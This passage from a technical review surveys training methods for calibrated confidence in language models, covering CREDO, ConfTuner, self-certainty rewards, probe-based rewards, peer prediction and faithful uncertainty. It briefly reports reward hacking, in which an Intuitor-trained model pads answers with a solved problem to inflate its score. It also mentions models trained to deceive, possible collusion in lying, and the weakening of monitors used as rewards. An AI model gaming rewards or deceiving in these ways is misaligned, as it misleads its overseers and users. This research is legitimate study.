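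The other drawback is that the calibration loss has no direct gradient through a sampled number, so the model has to sample a better number before training can reward it. If the better number is 0.3 and the model writes it on 2% of runs, 85% of groups of eight responses won't contain it.

Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) describe a related obstacle in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*. They tested three off-the-shelf models on mathematics, and each stated a confidence below 0.5 in fewer than 5% of its responses. They prove that training's pull on each number is proportional to how often the model writes it. Suppose the true chance is 0.3, and the model writes 0.9 on 98% of runs and 0.3 on the rest. The pull towards 0.3 is then about a thirteenth of what it would be if the model wrote each number half the time.

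### How CREDO works

The model first writes an answer and a short analysis of what could be wrong with it. Then it writes one of two tokens that the researchers added to its vocabulary. It is instructed to write "high" if the answer is more likely right than wrong, and "low" otherwise. As with the true-or-false readout, the confidence $c$ is the probability of "high" divided by the combined probability of the two tokens, regardless of which one the model writes.

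The program then computes the loss as the squared difference between the readout and a target. The target has the same form as DCPO's, averaging the response's own result with the share of right answers among eight responses to the question. Training adjusts the model's weights directly to reduce this loss.

The model is still trained by reinforcement to produce the answer and the analysis. The answer gets a reward for being correct, and the analysis gets a higher reward when the readout that follows it is close to the target. As in DCPO, each reward affects only its own part of the response.

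Finally, CREDO gives more weight to surprising results. A response's surprise is the gap between its readout and its result, so a wrong answer with a readout of 0.9 has a surprise of 0.9. For code, the weight is 1 plus half the difference between the response's surprise and the group's average. If the average is 0.3, that wrong answer has a weight of 1.3, and a right answer with the same readout has a weight of 0.9. A larger weight increases the result's effect on training for the answer part of the response.

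### The bias from group accuracy

Including the group's accuracy makes the target less noisy. With eight responses, the target's variance on a given question is about a third of what it would be if the target were 1 or 0. But including the group's accuracy also pulls the readout towards the model's overall success rate on the question.

Suppose the model solves a problem 60% of the time, using one of two approaches equally often. One approach is right 90% of the time and the other 30%, and the model can tell which one it used. Its readouts should be 0.9 and 0.3. Fan and colleagues prove that the loss is lowest at

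$$c^* = \lambda\mu + (1-\lambda)p,$$

where $\mu$ is the chance that this response is right, $p$ is the success rate on the question, and $\lambda$ is 0.5625 with CREDO's settings. The best readouts are therefore about 0.77 and 0.43. Their average is still 0.6, but one is too low and the other too high. Larger groups don't help, because $\lambda$ then falls towards 0.5.

Wang and colleagues use a similar target and prove that it leaves the best confidence for each question unchanged. Their proof is consistent with the bias because it considers a single confidence per question, and the bias appears only when the model can tell its better responses from its worse ones. The bias is strongest when the target is the group's accuracy alone, as in COREA, a method that *CALIBER* (2026) describes. Training with that target doesn't reward a model for distinguishing right from wrong responses to the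 same question.

In single training runs, CREDO's calibration error on code was lower when the target was the response's own result (0.034) than when it was the mixture (0.052). The mixture gave a lower calibration error on mathematics and a better Brier score on both subjects, so its reduced noise may be worth some bias.

### Results on mathematics and code

The next table averages results from three training runs over seven sets of mathematics problems and four sets of programming tasks. The "reread" rows use the same trained models but replace the sampled number with the average implied by the model's digit probabilities. If a model has written "0." and gives probabilities of 0.5 to "9", 0.3 to "8" and 0.2 to "5" as the next digit, its reread confidence is 0.79.

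| Method | Accuracy, maths | ECE, maths | AUROC, maths | Accuracy, code | ECE, code | AUROC, code |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 70.6% | 0.199 | 0.775 | 58.1% | 0.182 | 0.753 |
| Correctness only, reread | 70.6% | 0.192 | 0.864 | 58.1% | 0.155 | 0.833 |
| RLCR | 68.2% | 0.159 | 0.831 | 55.3% | 0.075 | 0.815 |
| RLCR, reread | 68.2% | 0.163 | 0.852 | 55.3% | 0.080 | 0.818 |
| DCPO | 72.2% | 0.217 | 0.848 | 57.6% | 0.153 | 0.776 |
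| DCPO, reread | 72.2% | 0.188 | 0.858 | 57.6% | 0.152 | 0.849 |
| CREDO | 75.2% | 0.103 | 0.933 | 60.0% | 0.064 | 0.850 |

CREDO has the best average in every column, although RLCR's calibration error on code is close. Rereading confidence from the output probabilities improved discrimination for every baseline, so sampling had hidden some of the information in them. Rereading closes essentially all of the AUROC gap between DCPO and CREDO on code, but only about an eighth of it on mathematics. After rereading, the model trained on correctness alone distinguishes right from wrong mathematics answers slightly better than RLCR or DCPO. But rereading barely changes calibration error in most cases, because it averages the same inflated numbers.

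Fan and colleagues also tested each model on the other subject. Trained on code and tested on mathematics, CREDO had an ECE of 0.117 and an AUROC of 0.855, compared with 0.170 and 0.815 for RLCR and 0.205 and 0.755 for DCPO. Trained on mathematics and tested on code, CREDO had an ECE of 0.138, compared with 0.228 for RLCR and 0.330 for DCPO. CREDO's accuracy advantage didn't carry over. It solved 56.0% of the mathematics problems, and the model trained only on correctness solved 56.4%.

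### Where the gain comes from

CREDO differs from the other methods in both how the model expresses confidence and how that confidence is trained, so the researchers changed one at a time. They also tried a correctness-trained model with a small separate predictor, which took the model's activations as input and did not affect how the model learned to answer. Each setup was run only once.

| Version | Accuracy, maths | ECE, maths | AUROC, maths | ECE, code | AUROC, code |
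|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CREDO | 75.3% | 0.094 | 0.933 | 0.052 | 0.869 |
| Digit probabilities, trained directly | 67.6% | 0.251 | 0.671 | 0.180 | 0.724 |
| Two tokens, trained by reward only | 69.5% | 0.262 | 0.869 | 0.187 | 0.818 |
| Separate predictor | 70.2% | 0.106 | 0.902 | 0.125 | 0.832 |

Neither change improves calibration much by itself. Reading two reserved tokens without training them directly leaves the confidence badly calibrated, and training digit probabilities directly works even worse. The separate predictor is nearly as well calibrated as CREDO on mathematics, so most of the calibration gain there doesn't require the readout to influence the model's answers. The difference is larger on code.

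CREDO's higher accuracy seems to come mainly from the extra weight on surprising results. Without it, accuracy falls to 72.1% on mathematics and 57.2% on code, about the same as DCPO's. Adding the weighting to RLCR and DCPO helped much less. Fan and colleagues think this is because those models state so few different confidence values that the weights hardly vary within a group.

The accuracy gain is less certain than the calibration gain. When the researchers varied the settings, those used in the main comparison gave the highest accuracy on the test sets. A slightly weaker or stronger calibration loss lowered accuracy by about three to five points on both subjects, enough to remove the advantage over DCPO. The chosen settings did well across three runs, but the researchers tried the alternatives only once. Calibration on mathematics stayed better than RLCR's and DCPO's at every positive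 strength of the calibration loss they tried.

### Keeping the number in the text

Fan and colleagues argue that no change to the reward can remove the drawbacks of sampling a confidence number. Wang and colleagues kept the reward unchanged and added CalibSFT, a fine-tuning stage before reinforcement learning. They sampled 50 responses per question and assigned each a confidence based on whether it was correct and on the question's success rate. They then fine-tuned the model on equal numbers of examples at each confidence level. The model learned to state low confidence after wrong answers, but it was trained to reproduce the reasoning only from correct responses.

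This preparation improved all five reinforcement-learning methods tested. On mathematics, it reduced RLCR's ECE from 0.145 to 0.086 and raised its AUROC from 0.824 to 0.863. On general questions, RLCR's ECE fell from 0.312 to 0.182. Accuracy rose slightly in both cases. So confidence stated in the text doesn't have to collapse onto a few high numbers. The study used the same base model and source of mathematics questions as CREDO but different test sets, so we can't use its scores to determine which method is better.

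### ConfTuner

A developer can also train a stated number directly, without sampling it. Li, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *ConfTuner*, look up the model's probability for each number it could write as its confidence. If the model gives probability $q_i$ to the number $i$ on a scale from 0 to $N$, and $y$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the loss is

$$\sum_i q_i\left(y - \frac{i}{N}\right)^2.$$

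This "tokenized Brier score" is the average penalty the model would get if it sampled its confidence many times. A model that gives equal probability to "30" and "90" has a loss of 0.25 if the answer is right and 0.45 if it is wrong. If the answer has a 0.6 chance of being right, the expected loss is 0.33, the same as in the sampling example.

Li and colleagues prove that the loss is lowest when the model puts all its probability on the number closest to its true chance of being right. If that chance is 0.6, an ideal model writes "60" every time. It gives that token a probability of 1, and its confidence is the number the token stands for. In CREDO, the confidence is instead the probability the model gives to the "high" token.

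ConfTuner removes the sampling noise, but the gradient on a number still depends on how probable that number already is. CREDO has a milder version of this problem because the gradient of its squared error with respect to the model's raw scores includes the factor $c(1-c)$, which is 0.24 at a readout of 0.6 but only about 0.01 at 0.99. A direct gradient is therefore less noisy but can still be weak when the model starts out nearly certain.

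ConfTuner needs little training. It used 2,000 HotpotQA questions with one response each. The table gives averages over five question sets for a Llama model with 8 billion parameters.

| Confidence from | AUROC | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| Stated number, before training | 0.592 | 0.277 |
| True-or-false readout, no training | 0.669 | 0.343 |
| Separate linear classifier | 0.656 | 0.131 |
| Stated number, after ConfTuner | 0.674 | 0.108 |

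ConfTuner's main advantage over the untrained readout is calibration. On average, the two distinguish right from wrong answers about equally well, though the untrained readout was clearly better on TriviaQA, at 0.775 against 0.682. ConfTuner also helped some models much less than others. For example, a Qwen model's ECE on HotpotQA fell only from 0.631 to 0.421.

### Is a trained readout a credence?

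A trained readout resembles the credence that Hofweber and colleagues define from a model's probabilities of assent and dissent. The "high" token works like assent to the claim that the answer is right, and the "low" token like dissent. CREDO also trains the readout to match whether answers are correct, so truth is part of its standard of success, as Hofweber and colleagues' account of belief requires.

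The information may also have been present before the readout was trained to express it. When Fan and colleagues removed the direct calibration loss, the readout's AUROC on mathematics fell only from 0.933 to 0.880, while its ECE rose from 0.094 to 0.241. Direct training seems to have mostly corrected the size of the confidence values. This evidence is confounded, because the reward for the written analysis still depended on the readout.

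Guo, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly*, found similar evidence for stated confidence. They trained a model with essentially the same reward as RLCR and compared its activations before and after training. Training changed the model's predictions mainly at the confidence digit and left the overall geometry of its activations there nearly the same. The researchers conclude that training sharpened an existing confidence signal. If that is a reason to treat a readout as a credence, it is equally a reason to treat a stated number as one.

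The strongest reason to call the readout a report is that the developer decides what it measures. CREDO instructs the model to say whether the answer is more likely right than wrong. A speaker with a credence of 0.6 should always say yes, which would give a readout of 1. The readout approaches 0.6 only because the model is trained with a loss that favours that value. With a different training target, the same two tokens could measure something else, such as the length of the answer. The bias from group accuracy is a smaller example of this, since a model that can recognise a 0.9 chance of success learns to report 0.77.

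A model can also give a good estimate for an answer it didn't produce. Li and colleagues had their Llama model rate answers written by GPT-4o, and its ratings had an average ECE of 0.097, compared with 0.164 for GPT-4o's own. Accurate confidence therefore isn't evidence of access to whatever state produced the answer. It could still reflect a credence, because a person can also be confident in someone else's answer.

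By Herrmann and Levinstein's criteria, CREDO's readout does well on accuracy. It partly meets uniformity, since it also works on a second subject, though with a larger calibration error. The experiments don't test coherence. The readout does worst on use, because it comes after the answer and doesn't affect it. The training program uses the readout to weight surprising results, but the model itself doesn't use it. On this evidence, the readout is better described as a trained prediction of the grade than as the model's credence. The case for calling it a credence would be stronger if it guided what the model did next. Fan and colleagues suggest something like this for future work, with the model reconsidering uncertain steps before it settles on an answer.

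### When the confidence isn't in the text

In mathematics, CREDO's readouts gave a program 372 possible cutoffs for deciding which answers to show, compared with 22 for DCPO's stated numbers and 15 for RLCR's. Among the most confident half of answers, 98.6% of CREDO's were right, compared with 95.8% of DCPO's and 95.2% of RLCR's. On code, half of DCPO's answers shared its highest confidence value, so a program couldn't pick out the most reliable tenth. A readout is also the same every time for a given response.

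But a program needs access to the model's probabilities to use a readout, and Li and colleagues point out that users often don't have that access. A number in the text is available to anyone who has the answer, including someone who receives it copied into an email. The model can also use the number later in the conversation. With CREDO, the text contains only the token for "high" or "low", so the model has no record of whether its readout was 0.55 or 0.99.

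Guo and colleagues used stated confidence to decide when a model should look something up. Their trained model searched for evidence only when it stated low confidence, which it did on 48% of questions, and it answered 41.6% of questions correctly. An untrained model got 25.9% without searching and 28.4% when it always searched. A program that read the model's confidence from its output probabilities could make the same decision, so the experiment is stronger evidence for training confidence than for stating it in words.

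A developer could have a program print the readout beside the answer, for example as "A (60%)". But CREDO doesn't train the wording of the answer to match the number, so the model could still write "The treaty was definitely signed in A". The reader would then have to decide whether to believe the sentence or the number.

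## Using internal signals to grade the answer

CREDO and ConfTuner grade a model's confidence against the facts. A developer can also use the model's confidence to grade its answers. People might describe either method as rewarding internal credences, but the two methods teach the model different things.

Suppose a readout gives a confidence of 0.6 in A. If the facts score the readout, the reward depends on the treaty's date. If the readout does the scoring, answering A earns 0.6 and answering B earns 0.4, whatever the date. The best policy is then to answer A every time, even if every archive says B. (Rewards for faithful uncertainty use an internal signal differently again, as the standard for the confidence that the model states.)

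An internal signal can grade answers without an answer key, so a developer can use it where nobody knows the right answer or where checking each answer would cost too much.

### Rewarding certainty

Zhao, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason Without External Rewards*, trained models on mathematics problems without showing the training program any solutions. Their method, Intuitor, has one reward, self-certainty, which measures how far the model's next-word probabilities are from giving every token an equal chance. For a response of $n$ tokens and a vocabulary of $V$ tokens,

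$$\text{self-certainty} = -\frac{1}{nV}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{j=1}^{V}\ln(V\,p_{ij}),$$

where $p_{ij}$ is the probability of token $j$ at position $i$. If the vocabulary contained only "A" and "B", an even split would score 0, a 0.6/0.4 split 0.02, a 0.9/0.1 split 0.51 and a 0.99/0.01 split 1.61. The score has no upper limit, and the formula contains nothing about which answer is true.

Self-certainty also doesn't depend on which token the model then writes. If the model answered the treaty question in one word, A and B would get the same score. The reward can therefore affect the answer only through the text that leads up to it. In the main experiments, the model writes seven responses to each problem, and training favours those with above-average self-certainty.

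Suppose the model recalls one of two sets of clues about the treaty, each half the time. After the first set it gives A a probability of 0.9, and after the second 0.3, so it answers A 60% of the time. At the final word, its self-certainty is 0.51 after the first set and 0.09 after the second. The program rewards self-certainty without looking up the date, so training makes the first set more common, and the overall probability of A rises towards 0.9. Among responses that use the first set, training then favours those that make the model even more certain, which moves the probability of A towards 1.

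He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, prove a similar result for majority voting, a related reward that gives 1 to responses with the most common answer among the samples and 0 to the rest. One complete update multiplies the odds of the most common answer by $e^{1/\beta}$, where $\beta$ is the strength of a penalty for moving away from the current model. With $\beta = 1$, three updates raise the probability of A from 0.6 to 0.80, 0.92 and then 0.97, and further updates bring it closer to 1. Real updates make only part of this change. The proof assumes that the most common answer never changes and becomes more probable at every step. He, Zuo and colleagues argue that other rewards based on a model's own certainty sharpen its preferences in the same way.

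Like majority voting, a correctness-only reward favours raising the model's probability of answering A from 0.6 to 1 if A is right in 60% of such cases. The two rewards have opposite effects when the model's most likely answer is usually wrong. If A is right in only 30% of cases, a correctness-only reward moves the model to B and raises its accuracy from 46% to 70%, while majority voting moves it to A and lowers its accuracy to 30%.

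### Early gains and later collapse

On problems like those in the experiments, models often assign the highest probability to the right answer, so rewarding certainty can improve accuracy. Zhao, Kang and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on 7,500 problems. The table shows its accuracy on two sets of mathematics problems and one set of programming tasks.

| Reward | School maths (GSM8K) | Competition maths (MATH500) | Programming |
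|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 67.3% | 54.4% | 9.3% |
| Correctness | 82.6% | 63.6% | 8.5% |
| Most common answer | 82.0% | 63.6% | 8.6% |
| Self-certainty | 79.2% | 61.2% | 15.3% |

Rewarding self-certainty worked nearly as well as rewarding correctness on mathematics and better on programming, although the model had trained only on mathematics. Some of the gains from this kind of training come from learning to respond in the expected format. A smaller Qwen model went from 0.2% to 71.1% on school mathematics, but before training it mostly produced repetitive nonsense when prompted as a chatbot. A Llama model that could already follow instructions improved much less on competition problems, from 43.6% to 47.6%, while correctness training brought it to 49.4%. Still, random rewards made the 3-billion-parameter model much worse, so self-certainty does carry some useful information.

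Intuitor also improved discrimination. Self-certainty separated right answers from wrong ones better after this training than after correctness training, although it rose for both. We can't calculate a calibration error from these scores, because self-certainty isn't a probability. With majority voting, if training continues until all the samples agree on every question, their agreement implies a confidence of 1, and the ECE equals the share of questions the model gets wrong.

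The gains depend on how developers use the signal. When Zhao, Kang and colleagues turned self-certainty into a differentiable loss, accuracy rose at first and then collapsed. Direct gradients helped in CREDO because its loss moves the readout towards actual results, while the self-certainty loss only increases certainty.

They also tried scoring responses with a copy of the original model that was not updated during training. After about 100 updates, the model in training began adding an extra, already solved problem to its responses, which raised its self-certainty score, but its accuracy collapsed. The model did not develop this behavior when its current version scored the responses, and the researchers concluded that keeping the scorer up to date prevents such exploitation.

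That conclusion rests on short training runs, since the main ones for the small models lasted only 58 updates. He et al. trained a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen model for longer and compared five rewards based on the model's own certainty or the agreement among its answers. Early on, majority voting matched training on the right answers. Later, the reward kept rising while accuracy fell. Self-certainty and majority voting lasted longest, but even with the most stable settings the researchers found, training collapsed after about 1,000 updates. *Learning to Reason with Selective Internal Feedback* (2026) reports a more extreme case, in which two small models became increasingly certain while their accuracy on competition mathematics fell to zero.

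He and colleagues also trained the model on 25 problems, one at a time, to see whether such rewards correct mistakes. On 22 of them, the model only became more certain of the answer it already favoured. On the other three, its answer changed from wrong to right twice and from right to wrong once.

Training showed some sign of wider benefits. Training on any of six problems that the model mostly got wrong led it to solve two other problems it had previously failed. But those were the same two problems that training had corrected directly, so they may have been unusually easy to fix.

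Rewarding certainty may therefore be more useful as a brief first stage. In Zhao, Kang and colleagues' experiments, rewarding self-certainty for one pass through the problems and then correctness for another gave 67.2% on competition mathematics, compared with 64.4% for rewarding correctness in both passes. Averaging the two signals didn't help.

### Fitting the grader to checked claims

*Features as Rewards* (Prasad, Watts and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that uses probes to reward a model for correcting or withdrawing doubtful claims in long factual answers. The method, called RLFR (reinforcement learning from feature rewards), does not rely on the model's certainty alone. The researchers work at Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of AI models.

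The researchers first had a 12-billion-parameter Gemma model answer about 21,000 prompts four times each. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro then picked out about 65 checkable claims per answer and checked each twice by searching the web. It labeled 65% of the roughly 5 million claims as supported, 23% as unsupported and 12% as undecided.

They used these results to train two probes on Gemma's activations, one to find the claims in an answer and the other to estimate whether each claim is false. The second probe had an AUROC of 0.94 on claims that Gemini had picked out from held-out answers.

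Next, the researchers showed Gemma its unsupported claims and let it maintain, retract or correct each one. For example, Gemma had written that the young Grace Kelly put on plays at the family estate, "Kylemore Manor", and a good correction would be that no such estate existed. Before training, Gemma maintained 39% of its unsupported claims. Only 15% of its corrections fixed the mistake without adding another, while 69% of its retractions withdrew what they should have. Gemini graded these attempts, and the researchers trained two more probes to predict the grades, one for corrections and one for retractions. Each had an AUROC of 0.88.

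These last two probes supply the reward. When the model in training writes a correction, a frozen copy of the original Gemma processes the text, and the probe reads the copy's activations. Changes to the trained model's own activations don't affect the copy, so the model can increase its reward only by writing something different. The program multiplies the probe's score by ratings for legibility and relevance, which the original Gemma gives in words.

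RLFR scores its probes against the facts before using them to score anything else. A false correction can therefore earn a high score only if the probe makes a mistake, whereas Intuitor can give a false answer a high reward just because the model is certain of it. This difference may also explain why a frozen scorer worked in RLFR but failed in Intuitor. Adding an easy, irrelevant problem raises average certainty, but it shouldn't raise a probe's score for a correction, and the relevance rating would count against it. Another possible reason is that RLFR's training was fairly short, at 360 updates.

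The probes found information that Gemma didn't express well in words. The researchers picked the best of 256 attempted corrections of each mistake, using either the probes' scores or Gemma's own ratings from 1 to 10. The probes' choices succeeded almost 15 percentage points more often. The researchers estimated that scoring the first 300 updates with the probes cost about $3,800, compared with about $344,000 if Gemini had checked everything on the web.

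### How much of the reduction comes from training

Prasad and colleagues report that their full system produces 58% fewer hallucinations than the original model. This system keeps running the probes after training. The probes flag doubtful claims as the model writes and select the best of 32 attempts to correct or retract each one. The system then inserts the chosen text into the answer before the model continues.

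The next table divides the reduction into three parts. The first is the drop in false claims when the trained model writes without help. The second comes from inserted corrections, which make the rest of the answer more accurate. The third comes from correcting or retracting the false claims themselves.

| System | Fewer false claims written | Effect on later text | Claims corrected or retracted | Total |
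|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model with probes | 0% | 26% | 5% | 31% |
| Trained model without probes | 10% | 0% | 0% | 10% |
| Trained model with probes, corrections kept separate | 10% | 0% | 21% | 31% |
| Full system | 10% | 35% | 13% | 58% |

(Goodfire's *Features as Rewards*, a web summary of the research, gives 25% where the table has 26%.)

Training alone gives a reduction of 10%, and running the probes on the untrained model gives about three times as much. But training also improves the corrections, so it adds 27 points to a system that already uses the probes. About one of those points comes from choosing among 32 attempts. A developer releasing the trained model without the probes should expect the 10%. The trained model made almost exactly as many claims per answer as the original, so this reduction reflects a real change in what the model asserts rather than fewer claims.

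The full system also leaves many errors in place. The probes missed 44% of the trained model's false claims. Of those they caught, the model properly corrected 22%, retracted 36% and mishandled 42%. About 15% of the claims the probes flagged weren't false. When the model retracts a claim, the reader still sees the false statement before the retraction.

Gemini supplied both the training labels and the final grades. If it consistently misjudged some kind of claim, the probes could learn the same mistake and still be graded as correct. The researchers checked samples by hand to guard against this.

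### Letting answers grade one another

A developer can also grade answers without an answer key or the model's internal signals. In *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026) adapted peer prediction, a method economists developed to get honest answers from people when nobody can check the answers. Several models answer the same question, and each answer earns a reward for helping a separate "expert" model predict the other answers.

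If $a$ is the answer we're scoring and $b$ is another model's answer, the score is

$$\ln P(b \mid a) - \ln P(b),$$

where both probabilities come from the expert. Suppose the expert gives a 0.5 probability to another model answering "A" about the treaty. If reading our model's answer raises this to 0.8, and the other model does say "A", our model scores 0.47. If a misleading answer lowers it to 0.4, our model scores −0.22. An empty reply that leaves the probability at 0.5 scores 0. The final score averages over the other models and any further experts.

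The expert doesn't need to know the right answer. The method assumes that a well-informed answer helps predict less informed ones, as someone who has solved a hard problem can often guess what mistakes others will make. In the theory, the expert also earns a logarithmic score for its own predictions, which gives it a reason to report its probabilities honestly.

Qiu and colleagues state a theorem that honesty is then an equilibrium, meaning that no model can expect to gain by lying if everyone else is honest. Under the theorem, no other equilibrium has a higher expected payoff. The theorem assumes that all the models and experts start with the same probabilities for what the others will answer. Qiu and colleagues call that assumption unrealistic and prove an approximate version of the theorem for large, varied groups whose starting probabilities differ within limits. Their theorems don't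 rule out models coordinating their lies.

"Honest" here means that a model reports its own answer. If all the models have learned the same misprinted date, they can honestly repeat it and predict one another's answers well. The theorem also assumes that each model has one answer to report, so a model gets no separate reward for saying that A is only 60% likely.

In the main training experiment, the researchers first trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on 50,000 deceptive answers, then used DPO to favour answers with high peer-prediction scores over those with low ones. This restored most of the lost accuracy, although the expert had only 135 million parameters. Using a 7-billion-parameter model as an ordinary judge of quality worked less well. The method can therefore undo a tendency to deceive, but the same training barely changed a Llama model that hadn't learned to deceive, so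 the experiment is weaker evidence that peer prediction can make an ordinary model more accurate.

All three methods use probabilities or activations as graders, but they differ in whose these are and in how the facts come in.

| Method | What does the grading | Where the facts come in |
|---|---|---|
| Intuitor | The current model's certainty | Only through what the model already knows |
| RLFR | Probes on a frozen copy of the model | Through web-checked claims, before training |
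| Peer prediction | Another model's predictions | Only through what the other models know |

### Keeping some signals out of the reward

Optimising a model against an internal measure can make that measure less informative, which matters because developers also want to use such measures to check models. If a probe wasn't part of the reward and its scores improve after training, the improvement is evidence that the model's claims have become more reliable. If the probe supplied the reward, its scores would probably rise even if the claims hadn't become more reliable, so the developer needs other evidence.

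A developer can therefore reserve some signals for evaluation, as a teacher keeps exam questions out of the practice material. Likewise, a developer who wants to check a model's chain of thought (the reasoning it writes before its answer) for signs of trouble has a reason to show the grader only the answer.

Developers who reserve a signal for evaluation give up an easy source of training feedback on things that are hard to check. How much they should reserve depends on how quickly training on a signal makes it unreliable, and RLFR provides some evidence that this needn't happen quickly. After training, Prasad and colleagues used the reward probes to select corrections, once with activations from the original model and once with activations from the trained one. The share of successful corrections and retractions was essentially the same. Goodfire takes this as an encouraging sign that developers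 can use probes in training and still rely on them for evaluation.

The evidence supports a narrower claim. The comparison comes from one training run, and choosing the best of 32 attempts depends only on how the probes rank them. In Bottman and Oblomkov's bluffing models, a probe's original cutoff stopped working even though the probe still ranked conclusions well, so a test based on ranking could miss this kind of failure. The two probes that flag false claims in RLFR never supplied the reward, so their continued usefulness is weak evidence about what happens to a signal that does. Prasad and colleagues also acknowledge that further optimisation could change the result.

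A developer can test this after training by using the web to check a fresh sample of claims, then comparing the results with the outputs of the rewarded probes and of some probes that played no part in the reward. If only the rewarded probes have become less accurate, training has probably spoiled them. If both groups have become less accurate, the model may have changed in ways that affect any probe fitted before training, and the developer would need to fit new ones.

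## Scoring hedged language against the model's uncertainty or the reader's forecasts

Chatbots mostly answer in prose, so people see "probably" or "I think" more often than "60%". Scoring rules take numbers, so a program has to interpret a hedge before scoring it.

Readers disagree about how much confidence a sentence expresses. In *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?* (2025), five annotators rated the confidence of sentences from 0 to 100. "If I recall correctly, it might have been 26 October 2021" got ratings from 45 to 65. An unhedged sentence about where two people first met got 70 to 85. *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* (2026) represents each hedge as a distribution of values instead of a single number.

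Models also use hedges differently from people. Duan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?*, assigned values to 115 hedges, such as 0.50 for "tossup", using an average of 336 human ratings for each. They then used these values to convert two models' hedges into numbers. The numbers separated right answers from wrong ones better than chance in seven of eight tests, but did worse than chance for GPT-4o on school mathematics. Fitting the values to each model's own record of right and wrong answers helped. A program can use the fitted values, but a person will still read "very likely" in the ordinary sense.

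A developer can avoid interpreting hedges by basing the reward partly on a single marker of doubt. Guo and colleagues trained a model to write such a marker whenever its reasoning seemed unreliable. A correct answer earned 5 points without the marker and 3.5 with it, and a wrong answer earned −2 without it and 0 with it. If the model's chance of being right is $c$, its expected score is $3.5c$ with the marker and $5c - 2(1-c) = 7c - 2$ without it, so using the marker gives a higher expected score when $c$ is below about 0.57.

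After training, 59% of wrong answers came with the marker, up from 38%. Accuracy rose from 18% to 29%, but some of the gain may be due to formatting, because the share of responses with a finished answer line rose from 59% to almost 100%.

Readers get the same warning from the marker whether the answer has a 0.5 or a 0.05 chance of being right. To reward graded wording such as "possibly" and "probably", a developer needs a standard for how strong the wording should be. That standard could be the model's uncertainty or the forecasts that readers make from the text.

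### Measuring faithful uncertainty

Faithful uncertainty requires the confidence in a model's wording to match its internal confidence, which researchers usually estimate by asking the same question repeatedly. In *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty* (2025), a judge model splits a response into separate claims, rates how decisively the response words each one, and compares each claim with the full text of other samples. If $d_i$ is the decisiveness of claim $i$ and $s_i$ is the share of samples that don't contradict it, the usual score for $n$ claims is

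$$\text{faithfulness} = 1 - \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}|d_i - s_i|.$$

Suppose a model writes that the treaty was definitely signed in A, possibly in spring. The judge rates the two claims at 1.0 and 0.4, and the samples support them at 0.6 and 0.5. The gaps are 0.4 and 0.1, which average 0.25, so the faithfulness is 1 − 0.25 = 0.75.

A simple average of these scores can overrate a model that always sounds certain. If the model's samples agree 95% of the time, it averages 0.95. Researchers therefore average the scores separately at each level of agreement and weight the levels equally, which gives such a model only about 0.5.

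The result also depends on how researchers estimate internal confidence. *Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) compares three estimators on the same reasoning traces and finds that faithfulness is lowest when internal confidence is estimated from agreement among samples. *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models* (2026) estimates internal confidence from output probabilities on classification tasks. Across 30 models, the confidence a model stated for an item was only weakly related to its internal confidence, though the relation was stronger on easier items.

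### How faithfulness differs from calibration

Suppose a model has learned a misprinted date, A. It answers A in 90% of samples and says it is 90% sure. Its stated confidence is faithful because it matches the samples, but it misleads the reader because the date is wrong. A second model was rewarded only for correctness in training, so it answers A every time. It has also learned to say that it is 60% sure, and answers like this one are right 60% of the time. Its stated confidence is calibrated, but it looks unfaithful because the samples all agree. The table gives the average Brier penalties.

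| Model | Penalty against the facts | Penalty against its samples |
|---|---|---|
| Answers A in 90% of samples, states 0.9, A is false | 0.81 | 0 |
| Always answers A, states 0.6, right 60% of the time | 0.24 | 0.16 |
| Always answers A, states 1, right 60% of the time | 0.40 | 0 |

A reward for matching the samples would move the model from the second row to the third, making its statements less useful. Even if the model's credence is really 0.6 and the samples mismeasure it, this reward will still teach the model to overstate its confidence.

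Some evidence suggests that this could happen in practice. In *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models*, Meyer, Rossi and colleagues (2026) asked two models 100 trivia questions. Stated confidence separated right from wrong answers with AUROCs of 0.956 and 0.937, compared with 0.765 and 0.790 for agreement with three further samples. All three samples agreed with the wrong answer in four of one model's nine errors and two of the other's eight. Rewarding these models for matching their stated confidence to sample agreement would therefore have trained them to make it a worse predictor of correctness.

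The study is very small, and the order of agreement and stated confidence can reverse. On 50 graduate-level science questions, *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) reports a rank correlation with correctness of 0.31 for agreement and 0.21 for stated confidence, a difference well within the margin of error.

### The argument for making faithfulness the goal

In *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*, Yona, Geva and Matias (2026) argue that developers should aim for faithful uncertainty because models can't separate true answers from false ones well enough to abstain only on the false ones. Most confidence signals in the studies they review have an AUROC between 0.70 and 0.85 on factual questions. In their simulation, a well-calibrated model is wrong 25% of the time and its confidence has an AUROC of 0.71. To reduce its error rate to 5% by abstaining, the model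 has to withhold 52% of its correct answers. At an AUROC of 0.85 it would still withhold about 28%, and the loss becomes negligible only at about 0.95.

If a model has 100 answers at a confidence of 0.6, abstaining on all of them discards about 60 correct answers. Hedging keeps those answers and warns the reader about the other 40. Yona and colleagues therefore propose reserving the word "hallucination" for confident errors and treating a hedged error as a hypothesis.

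They also argue that faithfulness is achievable. A model may be unable to find out whether A is true, but its confidence in A depends only on its own weights and the question, so in principle it can learn to report that confidence. A faithful model would still make "honest mistakes", which are false claims it is confident about, and only better knowledge can correct those.

The argument for hedging over abstaining is convincing when the reader can act on a hedge, like the editor who checks uncertain dates. But hedging doesn't help the model separate true answers from false ones. If a right and a wrong answer both have a confidence of 0.6, they get the same hedge, and the reader has to find out which is right. The new definition also counts fewer answers as hallucinations without reducing the number of false statements.

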